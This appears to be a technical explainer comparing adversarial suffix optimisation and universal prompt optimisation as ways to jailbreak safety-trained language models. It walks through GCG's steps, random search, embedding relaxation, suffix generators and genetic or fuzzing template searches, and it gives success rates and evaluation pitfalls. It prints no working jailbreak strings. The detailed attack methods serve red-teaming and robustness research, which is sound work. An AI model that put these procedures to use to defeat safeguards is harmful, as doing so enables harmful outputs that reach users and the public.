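# Adversarial suffix optimisation and universal prompt optimisation as jailbreak methods: how they differ and how to compare them fairly

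## What universal jailbreak prompts are and how the two methods differ

A universal jailbreak prompt is one fixed text that makes a safety-trained language model answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. People write some by hand and find others by automated search, mostly using two families of methods. Suffix optimisation searches token by token for a string to put after the request, usually producing gibberish. Prompt optimisation searches for readable text, which can be an instruction, a template with a gap for the request, or a system prompt (the standing instruction a chat model receives before the user's message).

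Developers first train language models on text scraped from the internet, which includes harmful material. They then train the models on example answers and human ratings of replies, so that the models refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct attack through the prompt, meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs.

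A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Jailbreaks are possible because a refusal is only a likely continuation of a harmful request, and extra tokens in the input can lower its probability.

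Researchers test attacks on sets of harmful requests. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each reply counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Judges differ in strictness. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) uses, among other measures, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses a classifier that grades the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and counts a reply as a success if it scores at least 0.65.

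Most published success rates also describe old models. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026) still used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o as its commercial targets. Current models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, but Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks, conclude that this does not make them robust to deliberate attacks. Robustness also varies widely between developers. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its July tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

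What an attacker can search for depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can see the model's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output. With grey-box access, they can see token probabilities, and with black-box access, only the text of the replies. Papers use these terms loosely, which can hide a real advantage. In *TASO*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call access black-box when the provider's interface returns log-probabilities for the top tokens (up to 20 for OpenAI). Mia's survey excludes logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, from black-box access. Vassilev and colleagues use grey-box for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

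### From triggers to suffixes

The search for one text that works on every input predates chat models. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. Adding a single word made one model label 99.43% of sentence pairs as contradictions, even though the first sentence in each pair implied the second. A six-token string made the text generator GPT-2 produce racist output whatever the user typed, and it also worked on a larger version of GPT-2 than the one used to optimise it. These models had not been trained to refuse requests. The GPT-2 triggers were nonsense, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) soon reported universal triggers that looked natural to human readers.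 Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, then applied the idea to chat models with safety training. They left the request unchanged, appended 20 tokens and optimised those tokens to make an agreeing reply more probable. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single suffix from their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), succeeded on 84% of requests that were not used in the optimisation. The closest earlier method, AutoPrompt, succeeded on 35%, and two others on 1% or less. Much of the later suffix work listed in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's outline and changes one part, such as the target reply, the starting string or the position of the added tokens.

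### Universal, transferable and per-request

The title of Zou's paper names two properties that are easy to confuse, universality and transferability. A text is universal if it works on many requests. It is transferable if it works on models other than the source model, which is the one the attacker optimised it on. The model under attack is called the target model. "Per-request" describes the attack procedure rather than the text, and means that the attacker runs a new search for every request.

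Zou's results show that high universality does not guarantee high transfer. A suffix optimised on the open model Vicuna-7B succeeded on 98% of held-out requests to that same model. Suffixes optimised on two sizes of Vicuna succeeded at best 34.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude 2. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends both on how strongly the jailbreak works on the source model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names both models.

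Universal and per-request texts also overlap. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on the small model Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and then tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. So optimising a suffix for one request often produces a partly universal one. They therefore measure universality as the share of all test requests on which a suffix succeeds. This seems the right approach, since "universal" is vague without a number.

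The distinction matters in practice because, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, a universal text requires no access to the target model when it is used, and anyone can copy it. One person can run a compute-intensive search, and many people who could not have run it can then use the result.

Some methods produce a small set of texts instead of one. Hsu and colleagues optimise a set of templates jointly, so that each request needs only one member of the set to work. On held-out requests to Llama-2-7B, judged by the refusal-phrase rule, an early version of their method succeeded 27.9% of the time with one try and 48.1% with ten. Rajput and Subramanyam train a generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes and count a request as a success if any of several sampled suffixes works. Their 45% success rate on GPT-4o is therefore for several suffixes combined, and every individual suffix could have a much lower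 rate. As the set grows from one text to as many texts as requests, the method goes from an ordinary universal attack to what is effectively a per-request attack.

### One problem, three choices

Both families are trying to solve the same problem. Let $q$ be a request drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, $s$ the text under search, and $S$ the set of texts the method allows. Write $C(s,q)$ for the two combined, whether $s$ follows the request or surrounds it. The target model $f$ replies to the combination, and the judge's verdict $\ell$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The universal prompt to look for is

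$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in S} J(s),\qquad J(s)=\Pr_{q\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\ell\big(f(C(s,q)),\,q\big)=1\big].$$

Rajput and Subramanyam define the suffix version this way, and $J(s)$ is in effect Ben-Tov's universality score. If the model samples its replies at random, the probability is also taken over that randomness. Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, so an attacker optimises on a few training requests (25 in Zou's case) and estimates $J$ on held-out ones.

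A per-request attack moves the maximum inside the average. With $p(s,q)$ for the probability that $s$ succeeds on $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{s\in S}p(s,q)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{s\in S}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[p(s,q)\big].$$

A perfect per-request search can never do worse than a perfect universal one, because it could always reuse the universal text. Real per-request searches can do worse. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when Zou's group ran it separately for each, compared with 84% for one shared suffix. The two sets of test requests may have differed, but a 28-point gap is hard to explain that way. Working suffixes very probably existed for many of the failed requests, and the per-request searches missed them. A low success rate can therefore result from a weak search as well as from a robust model.

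The two families differ first in $S$. For suffix optimisation, $S$ is every string of a given length over the vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, there are about $10^{90}$ such strings, nearly all of them meaningless. For prompt optimisation, $S$ is whatever an attacker model (a language model that writes or edits candidates) tends to produce, or whatever a series of edits can reach from a seed text, so it can't be defined as precisely.

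They differ next in the score that guides the search. The judge's verdict is a poor guide, since almost every early candidate fails and a row of zeros gives no hint of which failure came closest. Suffix methods usually substitute the probability of an agreeing opening. For training requests $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and openings $y_1,\dots,y_m$ that accept them, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\big(y_j\mid C(s,q_j)\big).$$

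This quantity shifts slightly with every change of token, and it has a gradient. Zou and colleagues preferred it to the probability of one complete harmful answer because many different answers would count as success, and because a full answer fits only one request. But a model can agree in its first words and then fail to answer the request. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a score cannot distinguish a cautious hedge from an answer someone could act on, and uses a small model to rate the harmfulness of the whole reply. Many prompt-optimisation methods also use a judge model to grade full replies.

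Wang and colleagues make the trade-off explicit by splitting the probability of success according to how the reply begins. If $A$ stands for an agreeing opening and $B$ for a refusing one,

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(A)\Pr(\text{success}\mid A)+\Pr(B)\Pr(\text{success}\mid B),$$

and the second product is generally small. On their account a suffix raises $\Pr(A)$ but does little for the quality of what follows, whereas a template improves what follows but has a weaker hold on the first tokens. I would be a tidy division of labour if it held throughout.

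Ben-Tov and colleagues found evidence that GCG suffixes do more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing. When they wrote the agreeing opening into the reply themselves, many suffixes still raised the success rate above what the opening achieved alone.

The last difference is the search procedure. GCG uses gradients to pick promising token swaps and tests a sample of them. Prompt optimisation more often uses an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best candidates, or an attacker model, which rewrites a prompt based on the result of the previous attempt.

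### Where the names overlap

These three choices are often made in the same combinations, which is why two family names seem to be enough, but other combinations are possible. A suffix is also a prompt, and Zou's group titled their algorithm for universal suffixes "Universal Prompt Optimization". Hsu and colleagues call the templates they search for "adversarial suffixes", and they guide the search with the probability that the reply opens by agreeing, as GCG does. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, use a genetic algorithm, which is more common in prompt optimisation, to find universal suffixes made of meaningless tokens. They see only the text of replies, and score a candidate by how close the reply is in meaning to a desired one. TASO optimises a template and a suffix in turn.

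| Method | Allowed text | Score guiding the search | Search procedure | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Suffix of any tokens | Probability of an agreeing opening | Gradient-guided token swaps | Universal or per-request |
| Lapid and colleagues | Suffix of any tokens | Similarity of the reply to a desired reply | Genetic algorithm | Universal |
| Hsu and colleagues | Templates written by an attacker model | Probability of an agreeing opening | Beam search, which keeps the best few partial texts | Universal set |
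| Wang and colleagues | Readable template plus suffix | Agreeing opening for the suffix, judged replies for the template | Token search alternating with attacker-model edits | Per-request |
| Wu and colleagues | The request itself, with words changed | Harmfulness of the whole reply | Beam search over word edits | Per-request |

Published taxonomies also classify these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues sort them by the kind of text. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that optimise an objective function from those that loop through an attacker model, a target and a judge, which is closer to sorting by search procedure. Mia and colleagues sort first by access to the target model. Lapid's attack falls under suffix optimisation in the first scheme, in the same category as GCG in the second, and in a different category from GCG in the third.

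A comparison of the two families must therefore state which of the three choices it varies: allowed text, score or search procedure. Wu and colleagues report that ECHO succeeded on 80.38% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B when taking the best of 25 prompts, and on 65.96% with one prompt, as judged by a standard classifier. GCG succeeded on 30%. ECHO's lead is large either way, but the methods differ in all three choices, so these results cannot show which differences account for it. The same paper describes a better-controlled test, which keeps ECHO's search and allowed text and replaces only the harmfulness score with the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing.

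## How a universal suffix is optimised

GCG starts from a meaningless placeholder suffix and replaces one token at a time over hundreds of steps. At each step, it tests several hundred replacements and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. It uses gradients to choose which replacements to test, so it needs white-box access.

### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

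The attacker first writes an agreeing opening for the request, which stays fixed during the search. If it consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the loss for a single request $q$ is

$$\ell(s)=-\log p\big(y\mid C(s,q)\big)=-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p\big(y_t\mid C(s,q),\,y_{<t}\big).$$

Each term measures how improbable one token of the opening is, given the prompt and the opening so far. The loss would be zero if the model gave this exact opening a probability of 1. The opening both agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues added the restatement because a suffix could easily get a bare word of agreement by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

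The next stage is the gradient. A model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, containing a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $E$ to get the token's embedding, the row of numbers $E_v$ that represents token $v$ inside the model. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at each suffix position $i$. The predicted change in loss from replacing the current token $s_i$ with $v$ is then

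$$\widehat{\Delta}_{i,v}=(E_v-E_{s_i})^{\top}g_i .$$

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is a prediction for about 640,000 possible swaps from a single pass.

GCG uses these predictions to shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative predicted change in loss at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random and applies each one separately to the current suffix. It then runs a forward pass on each of the 512 new suffixes to compute its true loss, and continues from the one with the lowest. These forward passes take up most of the computation. Zou's group repeated this process for 500 steps.

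In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

The older AutoPrompt works almost identically, except that at each step it picks one position in advance and spends all its trials there. GCG spreads the same number of trials over every position. In a test where the model had to output an exact harmful string, this change raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to 88% with Vicuna-7B, and from 3% to 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

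### Why the gradient only makes the shortlist

A gradient is only reliable for very small changes, but swapping a token jumps from one embedding to another, and the loss can curve between them. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) compares this to a transfer attack, because the gradient comes from a smooth substitute for the real problem, and a change that works on the substitute may not work on the original.

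*ADAPT* (2026) measured the accuracy of the gradient's predictions in a different application of GCG, one that searches for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model. Accurate predictions would place the swaps that lowered the loss near the top of the gradient's ranking. The top ranks did hold more than their share of these swaps, but the rest were spread almost evenly. The gradient also favoured some common tokens and undervalued others that would have helped. Jailbreak losses may behave somewhat differently, but the approximation is the same.

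Part of the error comes from how GCG ranks tokens. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the predicted change combines the direction of the jump with its length. Suppose one token lies 10 units away in a direction that only loosely matches the downhill direction (a cosine of 0.3), and another lies 2 units away in nearly the right direction (0.9). For a gradient of length 1, the first scores 3.0 and the second 1.8, so GCG ranks the first higher, even though the local approximation is less reliable for the longer jump. TAO-Attack separates the two factors and gives priority to direction.

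These errors do limited damage because the final choice between candidates is based on their true loss, measured by running the model on each one. A poor shortlist wastes trials, but it can't make a bad swap score better than a good one that was also tried. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one. This removes the backward pass and leaves the loss and the trials unchanged.

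### From one request to many

A universal search adds up this loss over the training requests, and over several source models $M$ if the suffix should also transfer:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{M}\sum_{j=1}^{m_c}\ell_{M,j}(s).$$

GCG clips each request's gradient to unit length, then sums the gradients in the same way. It uses the summed gradient to pick the shortlist and the summed loss to make the final choice. The number of requests currently used, $m_c$, starts at one and increases by one each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all the requests at once.

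An example with invented numbers shows how the sum changes the choice. Take two requests and three candidate swaps:

| | Loss on request 1 | Loss on request 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Swap A | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Swap B | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Swap C | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

A search for request 1 alone would choose A, and a search for request 2 alone would choose C. The universal search chooses B because it has the lowest total, and so the lowest average, even though it is not the best swap for either request.

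Converted back into probabilities, the losses under A are 55% and 5% for the two openings, an average of 30%. Under B they are 25% and 22%, an average of about 23%. B therefore has the lower summed loss even though its average probability is lower. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours even coverage over one strong result. This is often useful for a text meant to work on many requests, but it means that the search doesn't directly maximise the universality score $J(s)$, which averages success over requests.

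*Breadth Beats Depth* raises a related objection. A request on which the suffix already works still has a loss above zero, so the search can keep lowering that loss without any benefit. Raising the probability of one opening from 55% to 90% lowers the sum by about 0.5, roughly as much as raising another from 1% to 1.6%. Neither change is likely to turn a failure into a success. To address this, the paper proposes a second score that averages the loss over only the hardest half of the training requests.

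Adding source models is straightforward when they share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because their gradients then have entries for the same tokens. When Zou's group used two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, success on models outside the search rose for roughly the first half of the steps and then began to fall, while the loss kept decreasing. The suffix had started to fit peculiarities of its source models, so the suffix with the lowest loss did not transfer best.

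Other methods take the requests one at a time. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, compute the gradient for a single request, blend it into a running average of earlier gradients and make a swap before moving to the next request. On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate rose from 38.1% without the running average to 48.6% with the best setting. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the standard deviations across the five runs were 8.7 and 15.0 points, and each run's 100 test requests included the 20 used for training. The baseline also used one request's gradient at a time, unlike Zou's summed version.

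### Searching without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, use random search instead of gradients. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability that the reply begins with a chosen word of agreement. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts. The attack needs only grey-box access, and OpenAI's interface provided enough for it to work on GPT-4 models. The log-probabilities there varied even between identical queries, so the search probably accepted some changes because of noise.

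This attack combines the suffix with a long hand-written template that sets rules for how the model must reply. The request is inserted into the template before the search begins. Andriushchenko's group tuned the rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo, guided by the same log-probability, and adapted or replaced the template for models that resisted it. They also used what they call self-transfer, which starts the search on a difficult request with a suffix that worked on an easier one. The table gives success rates on 50 requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the maximum score. Dashes mark combinations for which the paper gives no figure.

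| Target model and template | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 100% | – | – |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, standard | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B, standard | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, customised | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2-7B, standard | 8% | – | 12% |
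| R2D2-7B, containing an example of compliance | 90% | 100% | – |

The search matters on the Llama models, where the template alone failed. But the choice of template can matter more. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the full search added 4 points to the standard template's score, while a different template added 82. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely, and adding random search helped little.

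The headline rate of 100% is easy to misread because Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a new suffix search for each request. The requests share only the template, which is readable text that people wrote. The result shows that a tuned template with a per-request suffix is a very strong attack, but it provides little evidence of how well random search finds a universal suffix.

The same group did use random search for universal strings in a 2024 competition. The organisers had planted a secret trigger in each of five Llama-2-7B models that switched off refusals when added to any request. Plain random search over 32,001 tokens was too inefficient, even for triggers of 5 to 15 tokens. The group reasoned that training on a trigger should move its tokens' embeddings further than others, so they compared the models to find those tokens. This cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 for four of the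 models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over these shorter lists won the competition. An ordinary safety-trained model has no planted trigger whose tokens can be found this way, which is a reason to expect universal search without gradients to be harder there.

### Searching between the tokens

Another approach removes the jumps by letting the attacker blend tokens at each position, say 60% of one and 40% of another, and feed the model the matching mixture of embeddings. The loss then changes smoothly with the percentages, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust all positions at once. Turning each blend back into a single token at the end is difficult, because a blend can have a lower loss than any real text. Two methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, produced no exact matches in Zou's test with harmful strings.

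Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use an update called exponentiated gradient descent. For each position, let $x_v$ be the share of token $v$ in the blend. The update multiplies every share by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales:

$$x_v\;\leftarrow\;\frac{x_v\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\partial F/\partial x_v\big)}{\sum_{u}x_u\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\partial F/\partial x_u\big)},$$

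where $F$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose three tokens each have a third of the blend, their gradients are 1, 0 and −1, and $\eta$ is 0.7. After one update their shares are 14%, 28% and 57%. Shares stay positive and add up to one automatically, whereas plain gradient descent would need a separate correction. Biswas and colleagues add penalty terms that push each blend towards a single token. After every update they also convert the blend into real tokens by taking the largest share at each position, compute the loss of that text and remember the best one so far.

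In per-request attacks on five open models, this method beat GCG on all of them, by between 2.5 points (MPT) and 10.5 points (Mistral). The test of a universal suffix is less informative, because Biswas and colleagues optimised one suffix on 50 requests from each of four datasets and then measured success on the same 50. The results, from 12.5% on Llama-2 to 52% on Mistral, measure how well a suffix fits its training requests, not how well it works on new ones. The paper's proof of convergence doesn't show that either. It doesn't cover the version with the Adam optimiser used in the experiments, and it applies to the blend rather than the text an attacker would send.

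*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) introduces Soft-GCG, a more recent relaxation method that also keeps a distribution over the vocabulary at each position. It was designed to run faster than GCG with similar performance.

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) handles the conversion problem by having the target model turn the optimised embeddings into text. It first optimises the embeddings of a 200-position suffix without requiring them to be blends of real tokens. It then inserts the result into a prompt as if it were a message and has the target model summarise it. The summary is fluent text, often about something harmless like an office software update. If the summary fails as a suffix, its embeddings become the starting point for another round, up to 15 rounds in all.

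This method's success is surprising because the summary looks unrelated to the request, but a control experiment suggests that the optimisation contributes. When Li and colleagues had the model summarise random embeddings, the resulting suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 42% for optimised ones.

For the universal version, they trained on 10 requests and tested on 200. LARGO succeeded on 22% of requests to Llama-2-7B and GCG on 9.5%, and the LARGO suffix had a perplexity of 19 compared with 1,094. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so LARGO's suffix looked far more like ordinary writing. The success rates need some discounting:

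- The published algorithm tries the suffix from each round on the test requests and returns the one that does best, so the 22% is partly a result of selection.
- GCG had to use LARGO's suffix length of 200 tokens, ten times its usual length. LARGO itself benefits greatly from length, with per-request success rising from 13% at 50 tokens to 65% at 300.
- The judge looked for keywords from the request and the absence of refusal phrases. Some of the printed successes mix the suffix's harmless subject into the answer and would be of little use to anyone. Under a stricter judge, LARGO's per-request rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 42% to 28%, and GCG's from 39% to 25.5%.

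### When a low loss is not a jailbreak

All of these searches, with or without gradients, target the start of the reply, which doesn't guarantee that the rest will be harmful. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a suffix that GCG found for Gemma 1.1 7B. It gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60%, but the model began as intended and then completed the reply harmlessly. A better optimiser wouldn't help here, because the suffix was already close to ideal as measured by GCG's loss.

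Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found a second problem, within the opening itself. Some suffixes had a low total loss but a high loss on the first token. For example, one suffix might give the first token of a ten-token opening a probability of 10% and the other nine 99% each, for a total loss of 2.4. Another might give all ten tokens 70%, for a total of 3.6. GCG ranks the first suffix higher because its total loss is lower. But with that suffix, the model will start with a different token nine times out of ten, probably beginning a refusal. The other nine tokens have high probabilities only because the loss calculation assumes that the model has already produced the tokens before them.

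Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with whole replies. At each step they collect up to four: a prepared opening or an earlier success, a random sample, the model's most likely reply and the most likely harmful reply found so far. A judge model gives each reply $y^{(i)}$ a harmfulness score $r_i$, and the search follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\,\nabla\log p\big(y^{(i)}\mid C(s,q)\big).$$

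Optimising the suffix raises the probability of replies that are more harmful than the others and lowers the probability of the rest. The usual loss is the special case where the fixed opening is the only reply considered.

This roughly doubled GCG's success on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, success rose from 2% to 50%. Because only the score changed, the comparison is good evidence that the usual loss limits GCG's success. An evaluator who ran only standard GCG would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly. However, these were per-request attacks, and generating and judging replies adds compute to each step.

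### Keeping more than one suffix

If the loss doesn't reliably predict success, it makes little sense to keep only the suffix with the lowest loss. In 2024 Liao and Sun tested keeping others from a universal search against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The suffix with the lowest loss succeeded on 39% of 100 test requests. They also saved the best suffix from each point in the run, 257 in all, and for 94% of the requests at least one of these succeeded.

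AmpleGCG is a language model trained on suffixes that had worked in per-request searches, and it writes new ones for any request. It could produce 200 in about four seconds, and with 200 tries per request it reached a 99% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, only about 11 of the 200 suffixes worked on a given request, a success rate of around 5% per suffix, so the 99% came from the number of tries. AmpleGCG is best seen as a way of reusing the results of compute-intensive searches. It established the line of trained generators that SALSA continued in 2026, but it was not a better method of finding one universal suffix.

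*Breadth Beats Depth* returns to optimising a single suffix, but splits the search into several shorter runs. Its method, BOSS, makes ten runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each, for the same total as one 500-step run. It chooses from all 14 end points, keeping only suffixes that have a low loss on nearly as many training requests as the best candidate does. It ranks these by a mix of the average loss over all the training requests and the average over the hardest half. BOSS makes the final choice without querying the target models.

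With 20 training requests and 200 test requests, BOSS raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average over seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. Much of the gain comes from better selection. Success on Llama-2 was 55.0% when BOSS used the new criteria only to choose which runs to continue and picked the winner by plain average loss, and 65.2% when it used the new criteria only for the final choice. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that searches produce good suffixes that are missed when the final choice is based on loss.

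The exact figures warrant caution. The paper's input template puts the optimised text before the request and adds a written instruction to begin the reply with a fixed opening, so the success rates reflect the combined effect of the text and the instruction. In a table of additional results with a different source model, the standard deviations are marked as placeholders still to be filled in. The main comparison used three random seeds and the same template with and without BOSS, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

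*SlotGCG* (2026) changes where the tokens go. It places probe tokens in every gap between the words of a request to find the most vulnerable gaps, then runs the standard GCG search on tokens inserted there. This suits an attack on one request, but a universal text would need a rule for placing the tokens in other requests, because the gaps are specific to each sentence.

### When the text becomes tokens again

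GCG edits a list of token IDs, but a user of a chat service can only send text. The service splits that text into tokens and may produce a different list. If the search has put the tokens "sun" and "light" next to each other, a tokenizer with a single token for "sunlight" will normally use that instead. The model then receives an input that the search never tested.

Many implementations guard against this by converting each candidate suffix to text and back, and discarding it if the tokens change. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, shows that this check misses merges at the edges, where the suffix meets the request or the markers around the user's message. Its own check converts the whole conversation this way. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, it caught a further 2% that no typed text could produce. At least one of these appeared in 94% of runs,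 and in some cases the share was as high as 15%.

Correcting this and other tokenisation errors, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, raised success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, weights and requests. The bugs had made GCG look weaker than it is. Tokenisation can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, study attacks that keep the text of a prompt unchanged but split it into unusual tokens. Such a split can be enough to get past safety training, and they found that it suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal. A suffix tested as a list of token numbers might therefore succeed because of a split that nobody could reproduce by typing.

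The tokenisation of a universal suffix needs to be checked on more than one request, because the text before the suffix changes each time. The suffix's first token may stay intact after one request but merge with the last word of another.

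## How a universal readable prompt is optimised

Searches for a readable prompt usually run in rounds. The attacker starts with one or more seed texts, combines each with a batch of training requests, sends the results to the target model and scores the replies. The attacker keeps the best-scoring texts, an algorithm or an attacker model edits them, and the next round tests the new versions.

Suffix optimisation follows a similar outline, but it can use a gradient to rank hundreds of thousands of token swaps in one pass. Sentence rewrites can't be ranked this way, so methods that optimise readable prompts depend more on good proposals. They differ mainly in what proposes the edits, what score ranks the results and how many prompts the search keeps.

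The score of a candidate $s$ is normally an average over a batch $B$:

$$\hat{J}(s)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B} r(s,q).$$

Here $r$ can be a judge's verdict of 0 or 1, a grade somewhere between them, or the log-probability of a response opening that agrees to the request. Small batches require fewer calls to the target but make the average noisy. Suppose 24 candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own batch of 20 requests. The best of the 24 will typically score about 70% by luck. The winner's score during the search is therefore too high on average, and an unbiased estimate requires held-out requests.

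### From genetic search to fuzzing

The first automated searches of this kind used genetic algorithms. In 2023 Lapid and colleagues started with 10, 20 or 30 random token strings. In each generation, higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents, crossover joined pieces of two parents, and mutation replaced a random token. Scoring every string on 50 random training requests for 100 generations took between 50,000 and 150,000 calls to the target. The group held out 30% of its requests for testing, which some later studies did not. The procedure did not favour real words, so it produced gibberish. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) still evolves a universal suffix with a genetic algorithm.

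AutoDAN, also from 2023, gets more readable text from a genetic algorithm by changing the starting population. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this population consists of hand-written jailbreak templates, which crossover and mutation then alter. GPTFuzzer, from the same year, is based on fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program mutated inputs until one makes it fail. It also starts from hand-written templates and mutates them in various ways.

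Two 2026 papers still use fuzzing. *NeuronFuzz* ranks templates by a "safety alarm" score taken from safety-related neurons in the target model. After 20 rounds on 100 separate training requests, at least one of its five best templates worked on 90% or more of the test requests for four models, and on 82% for Gemma-4-E4B-it. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* mutates the chat template, the formatting that separates the turns of a conversation. Its ranking excludes templates that succeed often but degrade the quality of the replies.

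### Optimising a set of prompts

A single prompt rarely works on every request, and different prompts tend to fail on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three instructions for the attacker model in PAIR, a per-request attack. The best instruction reached a 69% attack success rate on Mistral-7B, while the three together reached 88%.

JUMP, the method of Hsu and colleagues, aims for this kind of coverage with universal prompts. It looks for a set $P$ that minimises

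$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\min_{s\in P}\;\ell_j(s),$$

where $\ell_j(s)$ is the usual loss on an agreeing opening for request $j$. Only the best prompt for each request counts. Suppose one prompt has losses of 0.5 and 3.0 on two requests, and another has 3.0 and 0.6. Either would be a poor universal prompt, with a total of 3.5 or 3.6. As a pair they total only 1.1, which beats a compromise prompt that has a loss of 1.5 on both.

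JUMP builds its prompts one token at a time. It extends an earlier per-request method, BEAST, and works as follows:

1. It starts with 50 templates and gives each its own random batch of 20 training requests.
2. At each step it picks six templates at random. An attacker model reads each one, filled in with a request, and proposes 50 possible next tokens.
3. It computes the target's average loss over the template's batch for every proposal, and keeps the token with the lowest. One step therefore takes about 6,000 loss calculations.

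The attacker model's weights never change. The model proposes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so the text should be more natural than GCG's, although the search then selects whichever proposal lowers the loss most.

This algorithm only partly follows the objective. It minimises each template's average loss on that template's own batch, even if another template already handles those requests. The 50 templates can differ because their batches and sampled tokens differ, but the algorithm does not reward them for covering different requests.

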